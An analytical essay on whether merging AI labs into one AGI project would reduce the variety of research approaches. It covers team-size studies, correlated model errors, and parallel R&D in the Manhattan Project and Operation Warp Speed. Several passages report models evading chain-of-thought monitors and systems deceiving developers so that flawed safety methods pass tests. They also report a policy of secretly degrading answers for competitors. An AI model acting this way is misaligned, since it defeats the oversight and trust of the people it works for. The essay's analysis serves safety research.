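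Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that those with several authors were still more likely to be among the 5 per cent that most strongly developed earlier work. This supports the half of the original claim that says large teams produce more papers that build on earlier work, but not the half that says small teams produce more that overturn it. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index depends on the length of the reference list. Until they resolve this, the claim that small teams are more disruptive is weak support for keeping AI developers separate.

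In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined how research money should be divided by comparing the grants and publications of 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding to the power b. If b is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact, and the money would achieve more if it were split between two researchers.

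For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and 0.84 in chemistry, so doubling a grant in animal biology was associated with only about 32 per cent more papers. But for total citations, b did not differ significantly in any of the three fields from 1, the value at which concentrating money does no harm.

Grant size was also only weakly related to impact, explaining between 3 and 28 per cent of the variation, depending on the field and the measure. This gives funders a reason to support more people, because two researchers have two chances of an unusually good result. Fortin and Currie calculated that the most-cited paper from one researcher with a double grant got 14 per cent fewer citations on average than the most-cited paper from two researchers with ordinary grants. The two researchers together also produced 20 per cent more highly cited papers. A unified project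 could gain the same advantage by funding more teams internally, as long as its managers did not try to pick the winners in advance.

### When a leading scientist dies

A field can have plenty of researchers and funders and still follow one person's ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 leading life scientists died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow topics these scientists had worked on to 31,142 similar topics whose leading scientists were still alive. Because scientists' deaths rarely have anything to do with the state of their field, this study comes closer to showing cause and effect than the others do.

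Relative to the comparison topics, the dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years the extra papers made up for the lost ones. The increase was greatest among the most influential work, where non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work on the topic. These newcomers addressed the topic's main questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere.

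The leading scientists had apparently not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. But control over money may have mattered after the death. In the more eminent scientists' topics, outsiders published more where few or none of the scientist's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. There was no such increase where more collaborators had, though that estimate is imprecise.

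The director of a unified AGI project could have influence through both fame and control of the budget. But it is uncertain how much science lost while the leading scientists were alive. The newcomers who entered their fields after their deaths did not publish more in total, because they gave up work on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues also say that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions to build on, and they decline to draw policy conclusions.

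### The amyloid hypothesis

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up drives the disease, so removing it should help. Critics say its supporters dominated the field and crowded out other ideas. IFLScience reports that doubts about the hypothesis itself grew after drugs repeatedly failed and a widely cited paper was retracted over doctored images. Its supporters can point to lecanemab and donanemab, two amyloid-clearing antibodies that regulators have approved in several countries.

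In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 trials of seven such antibodies in 20,342 people. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), patients on the drugs scored 0.11 standard deviations better on a standard test of mental ability after 18 months, which the reviewers called "little to no difference". Edo Richard, the senior author, said in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* that removing amyloid did not correlate with clinical benefit, and that researchers should explore other pathways.

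Other dementia researchers objected that the review had combined the two approved drugs with a larger number of failed ones. Susan Kohlhaas, research director of a dementia charity, told Nursing in Practice that only two of the 17 studies had tested the drugs now approved in the UK. The reviewers also considered those two drugs and called any effect at 18 months "trivial", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective*. Pulse reports that two weeks before the review appeared, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to pay for had reopened its consultation on both drugs after their manufacturers appealed.

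Even knowing for certain whether the drugs work would not show whether amyloid research crowded out other ideas. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, method A was better, but the best plan still put 36 people on method B. Amyloid could likewise be the most promising single idea in Alzheimer's research and still have received too much of the effort. If the drugs turned out to be useless, that would not show that a neglected idea would have worked. To test for crowding out, someone would have to find out which proposals funders turned down and how those ideas fared later.

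The case does show that a field can concentrate on one target without central direction. Eisai and Eli Lilly, which are separate companies, both developed antibodies against amyloid. The range of targets may now be growing, as several trials are testing drugs against another protein, tau. One specialist quoted in Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* expects doctors to combine amyloid and tau drugs within ten years.

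### What carries over to AI

None of these studies compares one organisation with several. Wu and colleagues measured team size by the number of names on each paper, so a group of five inside a company with thousands of employees counts as a small team. A unified project could consist of hundreds of small teams, and a competing lab could put 200 names on every paper. Large teams may also differ from small ones because they take on different problems. Comparing the same scientist's work in large and small teams removes only some of this difference, since a scientist may join a large team because a problem has reached the stage where it needs one.

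Scale is a further obstacle. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than a small team can afford, so the realistic alternative to one AGI project is a handful of very large companies. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that science often advances by building expensive facilities such as telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers. Fortin and Currie's data cannot show whether six such companies are better than one, because all the grants in their study were far below $700,000 a year. Frontier AI is also industrial research with extremely expensive equipment. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work, and they leave open whether the results hold for industrial research.

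The studies may be a better guide to safety research, because small groups can do some of it on models that someone else has trained. A unified project could let independent teams examine its models, much as one particle accelerator can serve many research groups. But those teams would need permission from the project whose methods they wanted to challenge, whereas the newcomers in Azoulay and colleagues' study could seek funding from an agency that the leading scientist did not run.

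## Do competing AI labs already work the same way?

A merger can destroy only the variety between the labs it combines. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already build similar systems and make them safe by similar methods, replacing them with a unified project would lose little variety. A flaw in one lab's system would also probably be in the others', so the labs would be less likely to succeed or fail independently.

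### Counting approaches

A simple count of approaches overstates variety when most of the effort goes into one of them. The effective number of approaches corrects for this by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares. If three approaches have 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the researchers, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and the effective number is 1/0.54, or about 1.9. The field has about as much variety as one split evenly between two approaches. A version based on Shannon entropy gives rare approaches more weight, and its result for the same field is about 2.2.

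Both versions depend on how someone distinguishes one approach from another, and neither accounts for whether two approaches would fail for the same reason.

The effective number for a whole field also doesn't show how the approaches are spread among organisations. If three equal-sized labs each work on a different method, the effective number is three, and closing two labs loses two methods. If each lab instead divides its staff evenly among all three methods, the effective number is still three, but closing two labs loses none. A merger therefore threatens variety most when the labs specialise in different methods.

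### Design, data, chips and staff

Nearly all frontier language models, the systems behind chatbots, use some form of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers train them on much of the same public text from the internet. Google designs its own chips and most of its rivals depend heavily on Nvidia's, but the same Taiwanese company manufactures both kinds. Staff also move between labs and take their habits with them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

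Some of these shared foundations matter more for safety than others. A weakness in how Transformers learn from internet text might make the labs' AIs misaligned, while a blockade of Taiwan would delay every lab at once but would not cause misalignment.

OpenAI has moved away from the usual design. GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, uses looped Transformers. These pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text, which could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. If other companies do copy it, this difference between labs will disappear.

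### Which safety methods the companies study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human or AI feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (turning a model's internal workings into concepts people understand) | 19 |
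| Robustness (preventing bad behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (for example, proving that a system will behave in certain ways) | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
| Model organisms (building small deceptive models to test remedies on) | 1 |
| Safety of several AIs interacting | 0 |
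| Controlling AIs that may be misaligned | 0 |

The effective number is about 4.2, so by this count the companies' research was concentrated but not a monoculture. However, most of these approaches arguably share the assumption that developers will train a large model by the usual methods and then correct, inspect or contain it. If only the two papers on safety by design reject that assumption, grouping the papers by it gives a split of 78 to 2 and an effective number of about 1.05. Much of the disagreement about whether AI safety is a monoculture is about which grouping is right, and that depends on whether the shared assumption is a likely point of failure.

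Even approaches with different names can turn out to be nearly the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) mentions that researchers proposed unlearning as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two have similar effects.

The map also leaves out unpublished work, which may be substantial. It counts papers instead of staff or money, and it is two years old. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on loss of control from any of the three companies they studied, but the review's entry for Google DeepMind includes a team working on it. At least one of the gaps has therefore started to close without central planning.

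Delaney and colleagues also asked why companies might work on each approach. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, which may be why it has attracted so much work. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little extra reason to study model organisms, interacting AIs or safety by design, and suggested that these approaches might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities paid for them. This supports the earlier suspicion that competition rewards variety in capabilities more than in safety.

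The wider field has changed its emphasis too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers trying to understand how models work fell from 55.9 per cent in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent, while agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. The early shares are unreliable because there were so few papers, and a smaller share of a much larger field need not mean fewer researchers. But theorists who doubt that anyone can make today's kind of AI safe now write a very small share of the published work.

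### Reading a model's reasoning

The large labs rely on many of the same safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and Anthropic has trained models to judge their own answers against such a document. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties precautions to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

The labs have also come to value a newer safeguard. Many models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity. Its authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

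In September 2026 the safeguard weakened at OpenAI, one of those labs. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought compared with earlier models. OpenAI said that models like Astra could evade its monitors, though it had found this largely in tests where it told the model to try. It also said that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. Gizmodo pointed out that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the joint paper, so the safeguard weakened even at a lab whose researchers had agreed it was fragile.

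If other labs adopt designs that make reasoning harder to read, they could all lose the same safeguard for the same reason, a common-cause failure. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would make the labs' designs more alike, but it could help preserve a variety of safeguards by keeping this one working.

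### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can test similarity more directly by comparing what the models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

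When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference. On Helm, the errors of two models from one company matched only 2.2 percentage points more often than those of two equally accurate models from different companies. On Hugging Face, where Kim and colleagues could also adjust for design and size, the difference was 6.6 points. Most of the shared error therefore also appears between models from different companies.

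Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so model error does not explain the whole gap.

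Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether similar models can supervise one another. They started from the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. If c is how often two models agree and e is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

(c − e)/(1 − e)

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

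Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 once the researchers allowed for better models deserving higher scores. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a rival company's model as 67 per cent correct, although the rival's model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

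Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so copying within a company does not explain the trend. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching away from the Transformer may not be enough to reverse it. If the trend continues, a lab that uses a rival's model to check its own will get a less independent check as both models improve. However, these results come from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that similarity causes AI judges' bias toward similar models.

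### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models built independently each get 95 per cent of the easy ones and 25 per cent of the hard ones right. Each scores 60 per cent overall. Someone who knew only that score would expect them to be right or wrong together on 52 per cent of questions, but the true figure is about 77 per cent. The formula would give these models a similarity of 0.5 even though they share nothing but the test.

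In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for difficulty in this way. Garg had worked on the study with Kim, and Raghavan had helped devise the hiring model of monoculture, so they were partly checking their own earlier work. On the Helm data, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative.

This does not rule out a monoculture among the Helm models, because the adjustment can hide real similarity. Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when other companies' models were included. They could not settle whether the Helm models are a monoculture. They concluded that some monoculture remains among the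 models on Hugging Face, which has more varied contributors, because those models form groups that seem to follow who made them.

The two explanations have different consequences for a merger. If models fail together because developers build them alike, using different methods could reduce shared failures, whether in separate companies or in one project. If they fail together because some problems are hard, even developers working independently would share failures, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

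### Forecasts and metaphors

The same dispute affects studies of forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. He suggests that the causes may include overlapping training data, similar designs and training on human feedback, which is a popular safety method.

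For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent forecasters is

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

With an error correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something surprising happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they reached their forecasts separately. Some of the correlation is therefore unavoidable. The models were also old by late 2026.

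*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Using different models helps, but even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 2.5 at that correlation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

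The best-known claim that AI models give similar answers concerns requests with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. In one example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all the answers seemed to compare it to a river or a weaver.

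In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think the comparison with unrelated requests was too weak a test, because two answers to one request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody had collected answers from people for comparison.

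Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, and many other images appeared less often. Using the entropy version, they calculated an effective number of 6.2 images. Much of that variety came from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Among answers that offered only one, the effective number was 1.9. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a research project that uses AI to generate ideas could get more variety from the models it already has.

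None of these studies tests whether two labs' alignment methods would fail together. Models that make the same mistakes in a chemistry quiz could still have different hidden aims. The studies do show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models are independent.

### Where the labs still differ

The clearest differences are in how labs release their models. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published models that anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic offers its models only through services that it or its partners control. Publication lets outsiders study a model closely, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. A unified project would probably have one release policy, which would end the current experiment with different policies and also end a source of separate risks.

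Some groups reject the usual approach. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, wants to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Most such groups are not frontier developers, so merging the largest labs would not directly close them. But a law that let only one organisation train the most advanced systems might prevent them from trying their ideas at full scale.

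The large labs also each pursue a variety of research. Google DeepMind's safety teams work on topics including interpretability, human oversight, automated alignment research and the incentives that lead AI systems to misbehave. If its rivals cover a similar range, most approaches would survive the loss of any one company. If the labs merged, the number of surviving approaches would depend on what the new management cancelled.

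### Narrowing without a merger

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski argues that a few private companies already decide "which research paths are permissible". Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities can rarely study the most advanced systems. He proposes a well-funded public research commons. It would still have less money than the largest labs, but might for that reason find alignment techniques they had overlooked. His main example of a company abusing its position is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which its model could secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing system. This shows control over competitors, but he does not identify a promising safety method that the companies have blocked.

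Cooperation could also make labs' methods more alike, through the common standards planned under the White House accord or through shared testing, since some labs have used the same outside contractor. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Lab. People who help write a joint document can still work differently afterwards, and a standard can require a result without prescribing a method. For example, a rule that a developer must be able to detect deception leaves more room for new ideas than a rule that it must read the chain of thought.

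### What sameness does to the case for merging

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each of four labs has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If their results were as closely correlated as different models' errors in the forecasting study, the four labs would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. This approximation is crude, but it shows how much correlation matters.

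| Four labs | At least one solves alignment | At least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87% | 19% |
| As correlated as the forecasting models | 61% | 9% |
| Identical | 40% | 5% |

A merged project with the same chances would match the bottom row. Merging independent labs would lower the chance of a solution by 47 percentage points and the risk of disaster by 14. Merging the correlated labs would lower them by 21 and 4 points. Similarity between labs weakens the main arguments both for and against merging, because a merger would remove less separate risk and less variety.

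However, the two columns need not have the same correlation. Whether a lab solves alignment depends largely on its methods, many of which the labs share. Whether it causes a disaster also depends on its security, its managers and how carefully it contains its systems, none of which the similarity studies measured. Labs that used identical methods but were careless in different ways could together have a 40 per cent chance of a solution and a 19 per cent chance of a disaster. Merging them would then reduce the danger without losing variety, provided the merged project was no more careless than a typical lab.

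However, labs that work alike today could take different approaches when a shared method fails. If reading a model's reasoning stopped working, one company might return to designs that kept the reasoning readable while another turned to interpretability. A unified project could try both, but only if it had kept people working on interpretability while reading the reasoning still seemed enough.

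## Running several approaches inside one programme

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, argued that paying people to develop an approach before it is needed often saves time and sometimes saves money. The Air Force was trying to specify whole weapons before development began, but the economists thought early estimates were too unreliable for that. They wanted the Air Force to start several designs and drop the weaker ones as it learned more.

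Richard Nelson studied parallel approaches, where a programme develops several solutions to one problem at the same time until it has the evidence to choose between them. He worked out how many designs to start in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and in a better-known article two years later. Parallel approaches make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

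### What a second prototype is worth

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through the arithmetic of Nelson's example, a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 per cent chance that the tests reveal a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once, but finishes only one aircraft.

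| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost if each month adds $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 | $146.2m |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If a month's delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

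At that price for delay, finding a good design saves $80 million, made up of $50 million in development and the value of 30 months of waiting. The second prototype raises the chance of finding one by 24 percentage points, so it is worth $19.2 million. The third is worth $11.5 million and the fourth $6.9 million, which is less than the $10 million it costs. If each prototype cost $20 million, the Air Force should build just one.

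These figures assume that the designs succeed or fail independently. Scherer warns that this may not hold when one organisation runs all the trials and favours certain broad technical approaches. If shared habits raised the chance that both designs were poor from 36 to 48 per cent, the second prototype would be worth $9.6 million, slightly less than its cost.

Scherer also points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, building one prototype and starting another only if the first is poor. Building up to three in turn costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. This approach is better if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. In Scherer's own simulations of research projects, spreading the trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, while third and fourth rounds added little.

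This complicates the case for a unified AGI project. Its supporters hope it would be less rushed, and with more time it would have less reason to fund several approaches at once. But trying approaches one at a time works only if the programme survives its failures. A poor fighter design wastes money and time, whereas a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might leave nobody able to try again.

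Competition does not reliably produce the right number of attempts either. Scherer notes that when society gains more from an invention than the inventor does, companies maximise profit by trying fewer approaches than would be best for society, although a race to be first may narrow the gap. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models the opposite problem, in which competing firms duplicate too much research. Alignment could suffer from both problems if companies repeated each other's work on profitable methods and neglected the rest.

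### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had one military head, General Leslie Groves, and pursued parallel approaches at almost every stage. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses published histories to reconstruct how the project's managers handled these approaches.

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium was easier to separate, but scientists had discovered it only in 1941 and knew almost nothing about it. Groves asked them how accurately they could estimate the amount a bomb would need. Their answer was within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000.

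In May 1942 officials were considering five ways to produce bomb material, and expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, warned that discarding two or three of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". His worry was reasonable, since according to Scherer the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites for separating uranium, but it proved unworkable and the project cancelled the plant less than a year later.

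Groves went further than the Air Force in Nelson's example, which finishes only one fighter design. He feared Germany would get the bomb first, so he built full-scale plants for several methods before anyone knew whether they would work. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates each site's cost through the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time.

| Site | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
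| K-25 | Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion | $512m |
| Y-12 | Separating uranium with electromagnets | $478m |
| S-50 | Separating uranium by thermal diffusion | $16m |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390m |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | $74m |

Los Alamos cost about a nineteenth as much as the four production sites together, so exploring several bomb designs was cheap. The laboratory gave priority to a gun design, which would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to start the explosion. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, also assigned a small group to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A still smaller group studied a fusion bomb that everyone knew would not be ready during the war.

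In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, the reaction would begin before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By then the whole project was spending $100 million a month, and all the routes to bomb material were also in trouble.

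Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The small group's research had already produced important findings, though some scientists still doubted that the design was possible. It worked in a test a year later, on 16 July 1945.

Implosion saved the plutonium route, but the project had another backup in the uranium gun bomb. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the project's leaders still expected in mid-1944 to have one uranium bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Without implosion, they would have had fewer bombs, and Hanford's plutonium would have been useless.

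Los Alamos staff, including the implosion group, heard about one another's work at a weekly meeting. In Zollman's model, well-connected researchers can agree too early. But the implosion group kept working on the second choice while the gun was still the favourite, because Oppenheimer had assigned them to it.

Lenfle also shows that the project combined competing methods as well as choosing between them. It had discarded thermal diffusion as less promising, but in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to slightly enrich the uranium fed into the other plants. Groves gave contractors 90 days to build the thermal diffusion plant, S-50. By spring 1945 the managers had settled on passing uranium from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12, using the three methods as stages of one process.

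This was possible because each plant took in uranium and enriched it further. It also required somebody with authority over all three, and Lenfle considers a powerful central management essential. Three rival companies, each protecting its own process, might never have connected the plants. On this point, the Manhattan Project is evidence for a unified project over competing labs.

However, it is a single case, famous because it succeeded, and it had wartime urgency and almost unlimited resources. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely other programmes use parallel approaches, though he thinks the famous examples are not unusual. DuPont, for instance, made 81 compounds in 1934 while looking for what became nylon, and took five further.

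### Operation Warp Speed

The US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines used separate companies rather than rival teams in one laboratory. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the programme began in May 2020 and that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of that year. The programme supported six vaccine candidates based on three platforms, or ways of provoking an immune response. It had planned to include a fourth platform but never supported a candidate that used it.

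| Platform | Candidate | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer/BioNTech | Authorised December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | Authorised December 2020 |
| Harmless carrier virus | Janssen | Authorised February 2021, restricted 2022 |
| Harmless carrier virus | AstraZeneca | Never authorised |
| Purified protein | Novavax | Authorised July 2022 |
| Purified protein | Sanofi/GSK | Never authorised |

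The two messenger RNA vaccines were both about 95 per cent effective in trials, although GAO notes that no licensed vaccine had used the technology before. Of the three platforms, only purified protein had a record of licensed vaccines, and it took longest. A manager who had backed only the proven option might have waited much longer for a vaccine. The AstraZeneca and Sanofi/GSK vaccines did not reach the American market, but European regulators approved both.

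As in the Manhattan Project, delay would have done so much harm that the government helped to pay for expensive large-scale manufacturing before it knew which vaccines worked. Companies began this manufacturing during their trials. But they needed many of the same scarce materials, so officials drew up a list of critical supplies common to all six companies. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, while the programme's goal was 300 million.

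The portfolio was also less varied than it looks. All six vaccines targeted the same spike protein on the surface of the virus. If that had been the wrong target, all six would have failed, even though they used three different platforms. A unified AGI project could similarly fund six safety teams that all relied on the same assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing.

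The programme decided early that a candidate had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020, produce results by mid-2021 and be ready by then for manufacture of more than 100 million doses. The final judge was the Food and Drug Administration, the medicines regulator, which did not run the programme. This mattered because the programme's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had been a senior executive at GSK, which was helping to develop one candidate, and had sat on the board of Moderna, which was developing another. An outside judge with a clear test limits the harm a manager's loyalties can do. Managers with no stake in any option would be better still, but few people know a field well enough to run such a programme without having worked for somebody in it.

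### When a bad method can pass the test

Unlike a fizzling bomb or an ineffective vaccine, a failed alignment method may go unnoticed, because a system that has learned to deceive its developers could behave well in every test. In that case, running more approaches has a drawback that is absent from Nelson's example.

Suppose each safety method has a 40 per cent chance of being sound. A project tests its methods independently. Sound methods always pass, but some flawed ones do too. The project then uses one of the methods that passed, chosen at random, or builds nothing if none did.

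| Flawed methods that pass | One method: sound system | One method: flawed system | Three methods: sound system | Three methods: flawed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| One in ten | 40% | 6% | 73% | 11% |
| Half | 40% | 30% | 56% | 42% |
| All | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

With a perfect test, going from one method to three almost doubles the chance of a sound system without raising the chance of a flawed one. With a test that half the flawed methods pass, the chance of a sound system rises by 16 percentage points and the chance of a flawed one by 12. With three methods, the project almost always finds one that passes, so it seldom stops. If the test cannot distinguish sound methods from flawed ones, extra methods make no difference.

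A project with three methods and a poor test would therefore gain more from improving the test than from adding a fourth method. If the test caught nine in ten flawed methods instead of half, the chance of a flawed system would fall from 42 to 11 per cent. Even good tests miss some faults. American regulators restricted Janssen's vaccine because of a rare clotting disorder that became clear only after millions of people had received it.

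Combining methods, as the Manhattan Project combined its uranium plants, could also help. If a developer reads a model's reasoning, inspects its internal workings and limits what it can do, a flaw would cause harm only if all three methods failed. But these methods may interfere with one another, which the uranium plants did not. For example, training a model to satisfy whoever reads its reasoning could teach it to write reasoning that looks harmless. Methods that need a different kind of system from the start also cannot be added to an existing model.

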